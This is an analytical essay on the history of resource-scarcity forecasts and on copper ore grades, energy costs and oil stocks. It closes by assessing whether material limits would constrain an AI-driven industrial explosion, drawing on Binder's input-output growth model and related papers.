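
North Sea oil is a clearer case of depletion than British coal. British output peaked in 1999 at about 2.9 million barrels a day and fell by roughly 60 percent by 2011. Weak demand cannot explain the fall, because the price of Brent rose from $18 a barrel to $111 over the same period. Taxes and better prospects abroad may have hastened the decline, but the large old fields were running down. The *Digest of United Kingdom Energy Statistics* (2025) reports that in 2024 oil and gas output were both at their lowest this century, and Britain's total energy production was 68 percent below its peak.

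Britain had been a net exporter of energy in the 1980s and 1990s. As the fields declined, the Treasury lost revenue and Aberdeen, the centre of the industry, lost jobs. Drivers and factories did not run short of oil, because they had always paid roughly the world price and could buy it from abroad.

Peru came closer to using up its guano, the dried droppings of seabirds. From the 1840s it sold guano to European and American farmers as fertiliser, mostly from the Chincha Islands, where the deposits were tens of metres deep. Labourers removed in about three decades what the birds had taken thousands of years to deposit. Guano had paid for most of the Peruvian government's spending, and the loss of the best deposits, along with heavy debts, led Peru to default in 1876. Farmers abroad switched to nitrate from the Atacama Desert and later to synthetic fertiliser, so the depletion did not reduce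 the world's harvests.

Running out of natural cryolite did less harm. Aluminium smelters dissolve their raw material in molten cryolite, and the only large deposit was in Greenland. The mine there closed in 1987 after the deposit ran out, but smelters could already buy synthetic cryolite.

Buyers in each of these cases could turn to other suppliers or substitutes. The cases are good evidence that deposits and regions run down, but they cannot show what would happen if the whole world depleted a resource with no substitute.

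### Failed forecasts of abundance

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors or nuclear fusion, but neither has produced electricity that cheap. In the early 1970s his successors expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had just over 100. Uranium was plentiful, but reactors cost far more and took far longer to build than their supporters had expected, and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

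Synthetic fuel was a similar disappointment. The Paley Commission cited an estimate that a large plant could deliver synthetic petrol to Los Angeles for 14.7 cents a gallon, only two cents more than petrol made from oil. Landsberg compared the passage to science fiction 35 years later. America had enormous deposits of oil shale, but nobody had found a way to turn them into fuel at a competitive price.

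The same forecasters could be too gloomy about one resource and too hopeful about another. In *The doomsday reckoning*, Lean (1998) recalls 1970s forecasts that the planet would be dying by 2000 and running largely on nuclear power.

### Scoring forecasts as a class

Nobody appears to have scored forecasts of scarcity as a separate class. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project, is the closest attempt. Her team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and the *Global 2000 Report*, and could check 435. They allowed a margin on either side of the target date equal to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast made in 1980 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1994 and 2006.

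| Forecasts | Right | Checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 152 | 435 | 35% |
| Natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| *Global 2000 Report* | 18 | 49 | 37% |
| *The Limits to Growth* | 2 | 3 | 67% |

Mullins estimated that random guesses would have been right 21 percent of the time. Resource forecasts did better, with 10 of 25 correct, but even in a random sample of that size, 10 successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. The sample was not random, because Open Philanthropy chose the documents for their rigour and relevance. Mullins also did not separate warnings of shortage from other forecasts about resources. *Mineral Consumption Forecasting*, a Bureau of Mines study by Bennett, put forecasts for nine minerals on a common basis, but checked them only against consumption in 1980 to 1983.

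Without a full count, a verdict depends heavily on who picks the examples. Critics naturally pick dramatic failures, since a correct forecast of somewhat higher copper prices is less interesting. The forecasts that can be scored today are also biased toward the most alarmist ones, because they include warnings that oil would be gone in fifteen years but not warnings about 2100. Some warnings may also prevent the shortages they describe. Cooper thought that the threat of scarcity might have prompted many of the savings in materials after 1950, although he gave little credit to the Paley Commission's advice.

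Selecting cases by outcome can also make the forecasters look better than they were. Anyone who starts from cases where output fell, such as British coal, the North Sea and Pennsylvania, can usually find someone who predicted the decline, but will miss the places where a similar warning proved wrong. Among forecasts of abundance, "too cheap to meter" is famous, but few people remember the many years in which officials expected adequate supplies and got them. A fairer test would be to choose the documents before looking at the outcomes, then score every forecast in them that is precise enough to check.

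## Why supply outran the forecasts

Most failed forecasts of shortage underestimated the same few responses by producers and consumers. Companies proved new reserves and learned to use poorer ore. Their customers switched materials, used less for each unit of output, and increased total demand more slowly than forecasters had assumed. These responses took years or decades, and demand kept growing in the meantime. Over 16 years, demand growing at 2 percent a year rises by 37 percent, while demand growing at 10 percent a year more than quadruples.

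### Replacing reserves

Companies have little reason to prove decades of supply in advance, so they replace reserves roughly as they use them. *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity* (Krautkraemer, 2005) reports that the United States produced 28 billion barrels of oil in the 1990s while its proved reserves fell by only 4.1 billion. Companies must have added about 24 billion barrels over the decade. Computer technology and directional drilling helped by cutting the cost of finding and developing American oil by two-thirds in two decades. World reserves grew by about 350 billion barrels in the 1980s, but this is weaker evidence because doubtful revisions by OPEC members account for most of the increase.

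Expanding an old mine is usually quicker than opening a new one. S&P Global found that 127 mines took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to commercial production, with a range of 6 to 32, according to The Golden Standard's *Why Aluminum Was Once Precious*. American copper output rose by 72 percent between 1985 and 1995, but significant mines opened after 1970 supplied only 3 percent of the 1995 total, as Tilton and Landsberg (1997) show in *Innovation, Productivity Growth, and the Survival of the U.S. Copper Industry*.

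Philibert and Arndt expect most future copper to come from existing mines too. They worry more about delay than about the amount of copper in the ground. Exploration companies spend far more than they used to but find fewer deposits, partly because they have already found most of those near the surface.

### Copper from poorer ore

Cornish miners in the 1770s dug ore containing about 12 percent copper, and ore from Michigan's mines was down to 2.6 percent by 1900. These figures come from the mineral economist Phillip Crowson, whose work Arizona Geology (2012) summarises. He warns of large gaps in the data, and a single rich district is a poor guide to the world average. That average was probably about 2 percent in 1900 and is now between 0.5 and 0.6 percent.

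The effort needed to mine a tonne of copper is roughly inversely proportional to the ore grade. Ignoring processing losses, a tonne of copper takes 50 tonnes of ore at 2 percent and 200 tonnes at 0.5 percent. With the same methods, mining, crushing and grinding the poorer ore would take about four times as much effort. Smelting would not, because mills first concentrate both ores to 20 to 30 percent copper.

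*Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production* (Rötzer and Schmidt, 2020) modelled the energy the copper industry needed in three periods, including the fuel burned to generate its electricity.

| | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore grade | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Tonnes of ore per tonne of copper | 59 | 77 | 143 |
| Gigajoules to mine and mill a tonne of ore | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
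| Gigajoules per tonne of finished copper | 70 | 53 | 69 |

The copper content of the ore fell by more than half, but producing a tonne of copper took no more energy at the end of the period than at the beginning. With 1930s methods, producing a tonne from ore containing 0.7 percent copper would have taken roughly 130 gigajoules.

Energy per tonne of ore halved between the 1930s and the 1970s, mainly because power stations became more efficient and the industry moved from underground mines to open pits. Open pits now supply about 90 percent of the ore, so the industry cannot repeat that move. Since the 1970s, energy per tonne of ore has risen by almost a quarter, because pits are deeper and miners remove more waste rock. Better smelters offset part of the increase.

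The inverse rule gives a good estimate of what happens next if methods stop improving. Smelting and refining take about 16 of the 69 gigajoules, which leaves 53 for mining and milling. If the grade falls from 0.7 to 0.5 percent, then

53 × 0.7 / 0.5 + 16 = 90 gigajoules

Rötzer and Schmidt's full model gives 89. Poorer ore can also need finer grinding to free smaller grains of copper mineral, which takes more energy. Rötzer and Schmidt calculate that halving the size of the ground particles would raise total energy use by about 8 percent.

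Crawford writes that a unit of copper now takes 16 times as much stone as in 1900 and that the industry has become about 16 times more efficient. The fall in ore grade accounts for only about a fourfold increase in stone. The 16-fold figure is plausible if it includes waste rock, since an open pit can produce several tonnes of waste for each tonne of ore, while an underground mine produces very little.

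### How quickly mining improved

Labour productivity in American copper mining nearly tripled between 1972 and 1992, according to Tilton and Landsberg. Over almost the same period, the average ore grade fell from 0.73 to 0.60 percent, which would have cut productivity by 18 percent if output per hour falls in proportion to grade. Technology therefore easily outpaced depletion when measured in hours of work. Output per unit of labour, capital and materials combined rose by only about 23 percent, as machines and purchased supplies replaced many of the workers. This second estimate is rougher because it relies on data for all metal mining.

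Copper mining productivity fell in the early 1970s, when prices were high, and more than doubled between 1980 and 1985, when low prices were driving mines out of business. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity prompts innovation by raising prices. To match cheaper foreign producers, the companies that survived bought larger trucks, put crushers and conveyor belts in their pits, and negotiated more flexible work rules.

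They also adopted a new way of extracting copper without a smelter. Workers sprinkle weak acid over heaps of ore or old mine waste, an organic solvent extracts the dissolved copper from the liquid, and an electric current deposits it as pure metal. In 1995 operating costs were about 39 cents a pound, compared with 60 cents for the traditional process. Adoption was slow even in the United States, which led the method's development. The first commercial plant opened in Arizona in 1968, but the method supplied only 6 percent of American copper in 1980 and 27 percent in 1995. It also worked poorly on the sulphide minerals that hold most of the world's copper, a limit that companies are still trying to overcome.

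Some mining costs have risen since then. The average cost of mining a tonne of copper ore rose from $14 in 2007 to $21 in 2017, according to *Early stage copper projects have grades one-third below operating mines*. After inflation, the increase was about a quarter. Because their ore grades are one-third lower, early-stage projects must also dig 50 percent more ore than operating mines for the same copper, so they need further improvements to keep up.

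### Switching materials and using less

American farmers' switch from draft animals to tractors is a well-measured case of substitution. In the 1920s about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for the animals, as Krautkraemer notes. Tractors freed that land to grow food for people, but the switch took about forty years. Farmers kept about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960.

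The main substitute for copper is aluminium, which conducts 61 percent as well and weighs less than a third as much. An aluminium cable therefore needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but is only half as heavy. Power companies already use aluminium for most overhead lines, but it is less suitable for compact equipment, which has no room for thicker wire. Philibert and Arndt cite an estimate by Schneider Electric's research institute that using 20 percent less copper in buildings would lower world demand by 5.4 percent by 2050.

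An economy can grow while using less material per unit of output, as the American economy did with oil. Until 1973, American oil use and economic output rose almost in step, according to Macmillan's *Natural Resources and Growth, Revisited*, a textbook chapter. North American oil use peaked in 1978 and was only slightly higher more than twenty years later. The American economy roughly doubled over that period, so oil use per dollar of output fell by nearly half, or about 3 percent a year.

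Some of that reduction came from burning other fuels in power stations and importing goods, and China's oil use doubled in the 1990s. But more efficient cars and factories saved a lot of oil. Those savings came slowly because people usually replace a car or a boiler only when it wears out.

Demand also grew more slowly for reasons that had little to do with scarcity or resource prices. World population growth fell from about 2 percent a year in 1970 to about 1 percent in 2020, mainly because families had fewer children.

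### Barnett and Morse

In 1963 the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse published *Scarcity and Growth*, the first systematic test of whether resources had become harder to obtain. They added up the labour and capital that American producers needed for each unit of output between 1870 and 1957. Population quadrupled in that time and mineral use rose 40-fold, so any effect of depletion should have been visible. The table gives their results as Krautkraemer reproduces them, with 1929 costs set at 100.

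| | 1870–1900 | 1929 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | 211 | 100 | 47 |
| Agriculture | 132 | 100 | 66 |
| Rest of the economy | 136 | 100 | 68 |

The cost of minerals fell by more than three-quarters, faster than costs in the rest of the economy. Timber was the exception. The labour needed to produce a given quantity of sawlogs rose by half. *Evolving Concerns*, a draft chapter on the history of worries about resource exhaustion, says that Barnett and Morse credited technology for most of the improvement. They also distinguished physical shortage from economic scarcity. Whalers nearly wiped out several species in the nineteenth century, but people could still light their homes cheaply because kerosene and electricity replaced whale oil.

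Later studies mostly confirmed the result for metals. *Increasing resource scarcity* compared costs after 1957 with earlier costs and found that most were still falling. But Hall and Hall (1984), in *Concepts and Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*, found that the unit costs of oil and gas, coal, and electricity reached their lowest point between 1968 and 1973 and then rose.

Barnett blamed the OPEC cartel and environmental rules for the rise in costs. Hall and Hall replied that coal and electricity costs had started rising before the 1973 embargo, and that pollution rules only made producers pay for damage they had previously imposed on others. The timing suggests that the cartel was not the whole explanation. But a coal company that has to restore the land it digs up faces higher costs even if it has plenty of coal, so the increase does not show that coal was running out.

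Unit cost also cannot reveal a coming shortage until that shortage raises costs. Scarcity rent, the value of ore in the ground, should reveal it earlier. Krautkraemer reports that most studies found this value falling over time, although the data are poor because owners seldom sell ore separately from the mine.

### A fixed stock or a rising cost

Hotelling's theory, World3 and Hubbert's curves are all based on a fixed stock. Adelman, Simon and Tilton argue that nobody needs to know the size of the stock, and focus instead on cost, which new knowledge can lower. Crawford goes furthest, writing that "There are no natural resources", because iron ore is useless to people who cannot smelt it.

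Both sides accept that the earth's copper is finite, but they disagree about whether the total amount affects anyone's decisions. A 2024 estimate by Stephen Kesler and Bruce Wilkinson puts the recoverable copper within 3.3 kilometres of the surface at 89 billion tonnes. That would last nearly 3,900 years at the present rate of mining, or about 220 years if mining grew by 2 percent a year. Philibert and Arndt doubt that companies will ever find more than a small fraction of the deeper deposits, because most exploration methods work reliably only to a few hundred metres. If they are right, the practical limit is the cost of finding and reaching the copper, as Adelman and Tilton would expect.

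Their approach explains why a finite stock need not run out, but, as Tilton accepts, it cannot show that costs will keep falling. Whether they do depends partly on how mining costs change as ore gets poorer. If costs rise gradually, improvements like those of the last century could offset the rise. If they jump at some point, the cheaper ore before the jump is in effect a fixed stock.

### Energy and the mineralogical barrier

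Ecological economists, who study the economy as a physical system, object that Barnett and Morse counted labour and capital but left out energy. Cleveland tested this on American data in *Natural Resource Scarcity and Economic Growth Revisited*. Output per unit of energy in mining rose from 1919 to the mid-1950s, then fell to half its peak. Mining companies had saved labour partly by burning more cheap fossil fuel. Farmers did the same with tractors, so some of the best examples of human ingenuity also depended on oil.

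This is a serious criticism of the 1963 result, but it does not show that the gains must reverse. Krautkraemer points out that American farms began to produce more per unit of energy after energy prices rose in the 1970s. Mines can also run on electricity from solar and wind power, and many in Chile have started to.

Energy is still a fairly small part of the price of copper. The 69 gigajoules needed to produce a tonne of copper equal about 11 barrels of oil, which would cost roughly $1,100 at $95 a barrel. That is about 9 percent of copper's recent price of $12,400 a tonne. By the inverse rule, producing a tonne from 0.25 percent ore would take about 164 gigajoules, or about $2,600 worth of oil. Trucks, labour and waste disposal would also cost more, but none of these costs would jump suddenly. Boliden's Aitik mine in Sweden already extracts ore of about that grade at a profit.

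The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that the energy needed to extract scarce metals would jump at lower ore grades. Five useful metals, including iron and aluminium, each make up more than about 0.1 percent of the earth's crust. The others are scarce, and in ordinary rock they mostly do not form their own minerals. Their atoms take the place of iron or other common elements in the crystals of common silicate minerals.

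In copper ore, the metal forms separate grains, which a mill can recover by crushing the rock, mixing it with water and chemicals, and floating the grains off. This doesn't work where copper is scattered as single atoms in silicate crystals, so a producer would have to break down the whole rock chemically. Skinner thought the shift from grains to scattered atoms came at roughly 0.1 percent copper. Estimates of the extra energy needed range from a hundredfold to a thousandfold. Even a hundredfold increase on today's 69 gigajoules would put the energy cost of copper above $100,000 a tonne.

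*Earth resources* (Skinner 1979) applied the argument to tin, tungsten, silver, lead, zinc and many other metals. If producers exhausted the traditional deposits, they would have to turn to common rock. The barrier matters less for copper wiring than for uses where only a scarce metal will do, because aluminium can replace copper in wiring, is abundant and has no such barrier.

Mineralogists can observe scarce metals replacing common elements inside crystals, and nobody disputes that flotation fails on such material. Skinner also proposed that scarce metals have two peaks of abundance, a small one in ore and a huge one in ordinary rock, with very little material in between. This is much less certain, because companies analyse rock they hope to mine, so geologists have few systematic measurements of rock just below ore grade. If the gap contains more copper than Skinner supposed, miners could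 keep moving to poorer ore for longer before they had to extract copper from ordinary rock.

The history of copper prices doesn't show whether the proposed barrier exists. The average mine works ore about six times as rich as the barrier grade, and even Aitik's ore is more than twice as rich, so costs could have fallen as they did since 1900 either way.

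## Calculations of material limits on AI-driven growth

The faster the economy grows, the sooner miners have to work ore with grades as low as Skinner's barrier. Some researchers expect AI to speed up growth enormously, because an AI that could do any human job could run the machines that dig ore, build factories and make more machines.

### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for the nonprofit Forethought, describes how AI-driven growth might unfold. At first AI directs human workers, who carry phones or other sensors so that it can watch and advise them. Better instructions, better-run firms and an influx of former office workers might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Eventually the machines become so small that they can copy themselves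 in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats do.

A shortage of workers prevents this today. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a new factory is useless without people to staff it. The economy therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) If factories could also make their own workers, companies could reinvest far more.

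Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first fully automated factories would double the number of robots in about a year. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to reproduce those assets. Running the factories day and night under better management might halve that time.

Davidson and Hadshar guess that raw materials will not hold this process back, though they call the question important for further research. One reason they give is that the human body does skilled physical work and consists mostly of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other common elements. This is good evidence that a capable robot need not contain scarce metals, but weak evidence about the chip plants and power grids the first robots would depend on. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the final limit, after world energy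 use has grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

### Energy demand and the limit of sunlight

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates how soon that limit could arrive. Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Smith at the rocket company Blue Origin. They apply the formula behind the exponential index of 1972 to the world's energy, of which people now use 633 exajoules a year.

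Their largest stock is deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors might one day burn. At present demand the oceans hold enough for 25 billion years. If demand grew by 15 percent a year, the supply would last

ln(0.15 × 25,000,000,000 + 1) / 0.15 = 147 years

Sunlight never runs out, but it arrives at a fixed rate. The Earth intercepts about 5.47 million exajoules a year, roughly 8,650 times present demand. To find when demand would catch up, divide the natural logarithm of 8,650, which is 9.07, by the growth rate:

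9.07 / 0.03 = 302 years

9.07 / 0.15 = 60 years

(Nachtrieb and Smith's own table of dates gives 333 and 67 years, because it rounds the logarithm up to 10.)

Waste heat could become a problem sooner. If energy demand grew by 15 percent a year, heat from fusion or other fuels would, by one calculation, bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after about 67 years. The same equations give 3°C of warming after only 38 years, when demand would be about 290 times its present level. Solar panels would add much less heat, because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that falls on it.

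The arithmetic is sound, but the 60-year result applies AI's growth rate to all energy use, including petrol and heating, from the first year. The 3 percent is roughly the recent growth rate of the world's electricity use, while the 15 percent is the growth rate of AI's electricity use over the past five years. AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and even that seems to be the International Energy Agency's figure for all data centres. If the 15 percent growth applied only to data centres, starting from about 1.5 exajoules in 2024, their demand would take about 100 years to match the sunlight reaching Earth.

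The growth would also have to continue without a break while demand rose more than 8,000-fold. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow it, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of text to train AI on. But they assume a constant growth rate, as Meadows and colleagues did for oil and copper, so none of these factors affects their result.

If AI also ran the mines, factories and robots, total energy use could grow as fast as AI, but then a rate of 15 percent would be too low. Energy demand would reach the limit set by sunlight after only 13 doublings, which would take 13 years if it doubled every year. Davidson and Hadshar estimate about the same room for growth, 10 to 13 doublings. The two papers agree fairly well about where energy would stop growth on Earth, but neither calculates whether metals or fuels would stop it earlier.

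### AI in World3

Growth in World3 slows as resources become more expensive to extract, so the model might seem better suited to that question. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, added AI to the 2004 version. They assumed that AI takes a share of industrial output and that each unit of this spending causes pollution through carbon emissions and discarded electronics, but less over time as computers become more efficient.

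With AI added to the standard run, pollution peaks later and 4 percent higher, and in 2100 it is 45 percent above the original run. The ecological footprint ends the century about 11 percent higher. Adding AI could only raise these figures, because the researchers modelled it solely as extra pollution. They did not change resource depletion or labour productivity, so AI in this version uses no additional copper and does not speed up factory building. They describe the work as a proof of concept and warn that new evidence could change any of their AI figures tenfold.

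Earlier that year, in *Limits to AI Growth*, Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025) studied the AI industry with causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show how each factor increases or reduces others. They identified six barriers to building ever larger AI systems: diminishing returns, a lack of new training data, poor returns for investors, a shortage of energy, demands for environmental accountability, and organised public resistance. They argue that the industry's ways around one barrier tend to cause damage elsewhere. More efficient chips, for example, make larger models affordable, so total energy use can still rise, as Jevons argued about steam engines and coal.

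The diagrams contain no quantities, so they don't show when a limit would be reached or which barrier would come first. The paper warns of overshoot and collapse, but its six barriers don't include a shortage of metals. Its doubts about technical progress also look dated, since by August 2026, as Binder notes, AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics.

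### How fast an economy could copy itself

Damon Binder, who works for the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made the most detailed estimate of how much depletion would slow an industrial explosion. His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Combined with data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out, the tables show how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything it made:

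yearly output = goods used up + worn-out equipment replaced + g × equipment in use

Suppose an economy makes only one kind of good. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of that good and requires 60 cents' worth of equipment, a tenth of which wears out each year. Replacing the worn-out equipment takes 6 cents, which leaves 44 cents for new equipment, so the economy can grow at a rate g of 0.44/0.60, or 73 percent a year.

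Binder solves this equation for 398 industries at once, using 2017 tables. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow fastest. In that mix, machinery's share of output is 16 times its present level, and metal production's is 11 times. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that factories run day and night, as in wartime, and he uses a mid-range estimate for the cost of computing that can match a worker's brain. Under these assumptions, output grows at a rate of 0.788 a year and doubles in ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46.

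To represent depletion, Binder increases the amount of equipment that mines and oil fields need for each unit of output. Depletion slows growth in much the same way in World3, where industry stops growing once extraction takes 42 percent of its capital. Binder's economy can put a larger share of its capital into extraction and still grow, because it gets far more output from its capital and consumes none of that output. Even if every kind of extraction needed 20 times as much equipment, it would grow at a rate of 0.166 a year and double in about four years.

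### Copper and poorer ore

Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and mines for iron and other ores to need about 1.5 times as much. Together these increases lower the growth rate from 0.788 to 0.768, which adds roughly eight days to the doubling time. The effect is small because mining is only about 4 percent of the supply chain for new equipment and buildings. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the rate would still be 0.751.

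The table shows Binder's estimates of how much more capital mining would need per tonne of metal as the economy grew, if methods did not improve.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium and iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Dysprosium is used in magnets that must work at high temperatures, and iridium in one type of equipment for making hydrogen. Both metals have substitutes, but magnets without rare earths are far weaker.

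Miners have extracted 800 million tonnes of copper so far. Binder assumes that nearly all of it is still in use, and so estimates that an economy five times as large would need 4 billion tonnes. The share in use is probably closer to two-thirds, which makes his estimate somewhat too high. After extracting that much, miners would be working ore with about 0.25 percent copper, half the present average, so each tonne of copper would take twice as much mining capital.

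The estimate becomes less reliable as the economy grows. Fivefold growth would take another 3.2 billion tonnes of copper, but geologists have identified only about 2.1 billion, so about a third would have to come from undiscovered deposits. Tenfold growth would take another 7.2 billion tonnes, more than the US Geological Survey's estimate of all remaining copper, including undiscovered deposits. Binder estimates that the ore grade would then be 0.15 percent, close to Skinner's barrier, and accepts that his cost curve probably no longer holds at that grade. At the baseline rate, an economy would grow tenfold in less than three years. Further growth would depend on new mining methods or on replacing copper with aluminium, which he considers practical for most electrical uses.

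Binder's multipliers measure cost, not how quickly companies could open mines. To double the world's stock of copper in one year, miners would have to extract 800 million tonnes, about 35 times what they now produce annually. Binder answers partly that an industrial explosion would require copying only mines, factories and power stations, not every house and office. He also expects several years of slower growth before the economy has the right mix of industries. In his model of that period, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

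### Oil and the switch to electricity

Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run short. Because oil is burned when used, he first had to estimate how much went into making things that still exist. Investment has been about a quarter of the world's economic output, and the industries that supply it use more energy per dollar than average. He concludes that about a third of the 1,572 billion barrels extracted by 2024, or roughly 500 billion, went into building today's capital.

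Doubling that capital would take another 500 billion barrels of oil. Vehicles and other users would burn more in the meantime, bringing the total to between 700 billion and 1,000 billion. Fivefold growth of the economy would need 2,500 billion to 3,500 billion barrels. Binder counts only about 1,500 billion as recoverable, so he rules out fivefold growth with present technology. He writes in the main text of his post that fourfold growth would largely exhaust the oil, but in the appendix he puts the limit at about twofold. Building the capital for fourfold growth would by itself use up the remaining oil, leaving none for other uses.

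Like many of the failed oil forecasts, this calculation relies on a fixed stock, and estimates of that stock differ widely. Nachtrieb and Smith cite an International Energy Agency figure of 6,160 billion barrels for the world's oil resources, four times Binder's remaining total. Much of that oil would be expensive, and nobody can yet extract some of it at a profit, but an economy five times as large would not use it all. A reader of Binder's post also pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas. Binder replied that he was describing present production methods and that there were plenty of substitutes.

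Climate change is a stronger reason to give up fossil fuels. By Binder's estimates, natural gas could support an economy 8 to 10 times as large as today's, and coal a far larger one, but burning that much would severely damage the climate. He therefore recalculated the growth rate for an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so he assumed one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel.

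| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Oil and gas needing 5 times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with 4 hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with 4 hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

Replacing fossil fuels therefore slows growth far more than poorer ore does. With solar power and batteries at 2030 costs, the economy takes about eight months longer to double. Another reader objected that four hours of battery storage cannot keep a solar grid running overnight, and Binder agreed. More storage would slow growth further, and so would long-distance power lines, which he left out of the calculation.

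The summary of his post suggests that the switch would slow growth less than this. To account for both poorer ore and a renewable grid, it doubles the equipment needed for mining and fossil fuels, which lowers the growth rate only to 0.70. Construction delays lower it further to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. His figures for a fully electric economy at 2030 costs, 0.45 to 0.50, are lower than that even before construction delays. In the later article, Binder is more cautious and says that at today's costs an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

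### Assumptions and objections

All these rates assume that robots and computers can do every job in mining, construction, manufacturing and power generation. Binder accepts that if full automation never happens, most economists may be right to forecast slow growth. If machines could do 19 tasks out of 20, he argues, people could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that displaced workers could learn the remaining task and would be willing to do it.

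He also assumes that nobody consumes the output. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. One reader asked why anyone would build so many factories if people did not want the goods. Others replied that countries in an arms race might, or that whoever controlled the machines might have projects of their own. The objection is about what people would choose, so it doesn't affect the estimate of what is physically possible.

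The tables cannot show a bottleneck within an industry. Several readers thought advanced chips would slow growth because the factories that make them are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he said he had not studied the question in detail. The tables also group gold and silver with iron. One reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the world economy produces. Electronics makers would use far less gold long before it became that expensive, but an industry-wide average cannot show how well they would manage with less gold.

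*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The comment is fair, because his model calculates the maximum speed at which an economy could grow once it has automated everything and reinvests as much as it can.

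Better production methods could raise that maximum. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaces some modern methods with older ones, from as far back as 1947, that used more labour and less equipment, and assumes cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Output then doubles every four to eight months. He has not recalculated the effects of depletion for these methods, and short-lived machines would increase the demand for newly mined metal unless recyclers recovered nearly all the metal in them.

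## Whether the past record applies to an economy doubling every year

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would hold back an industrial explosion, partly because resource limits have never stopped economic growth before. Past forecasts of scarcity failed because producers found more of each material and buyers learned to manage with less. On this argument, producers and buyers would do the same in an expansion driven by AI, so material limits would not halt it.

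### How much of the argument carries over

Forecasts that gave a date for the world to run out of a metal or fuel failed, but some regional forecasts came true. Critics tend to pick the most dramatic failures, so nobody knows the failure rate for all warnings of shortage.

Adaptation by producers explains only part of why the forecasts failed. About half of the error in the 1972 forecast of when copper would run out came from copper use growing more slowly than expected, and some of that slowdown had causes other than adaptation, such as falling birth rates. An economy that doubled every year would not have this slower growth to delay exhaustion.

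Larger reserves would also delay exhaustion by much less time. The copper stock turned out to be about six times as large as the figure in the 1972 table. If the stock again proved to be six times as large as expected while use doubled every year, the extra copper would last about two and a half years.

The argument therefore depends mainly on how quickly producers and buyers can adapt. World copper output has grown 40-fold since 1900, which is a little over five doublings in about 125 years. At one doubling a year, the same increase would take five years and four months.

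### Copper at one doubling a year

Flanagan puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and mine output in 2025 at 23 million. He also cites a USGS assessment of the copper still in the ground in 2015, with 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits and 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. The formula for the exponential index shows how long each stock would last. For reserves, if use doubles every year,

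ln(0.693 × 980/23 + 1) / 0.693 = 4.9 years

The last row of the table uses Kesler and Wilkinson's estimate of recoverable copper within 3.3 kilometres of the surface.

| Copper counted | Million tonnes | Use grows 3 percent a year | Use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 980 | 27 years | 5 years |
| All resources, including undiscovered deposits | 5,000 | 67 years | 7 years |
| Recoverable copper near the surface | 89,000 | 159 years | 11 years |

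Copper deposits take an average of 17.5 years to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026). If copper use grew 3 percent a year, a deposit discovered now would start producing about ten years before today's reserves ran out. If use doubled every year, it would start about ten years after today's resources had run out. Substitution and new methods have also been slow. American farmers' switch to tractors and the spread of copper extraction without a smelter both took decades.

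Nobody could use up the world's copper in seven years, though, because the mines to extract it don't exist. Copper use can double every year only if supply does. If new mines keep taking 17.5 years, use will grow more slowly and the copper will last longer.

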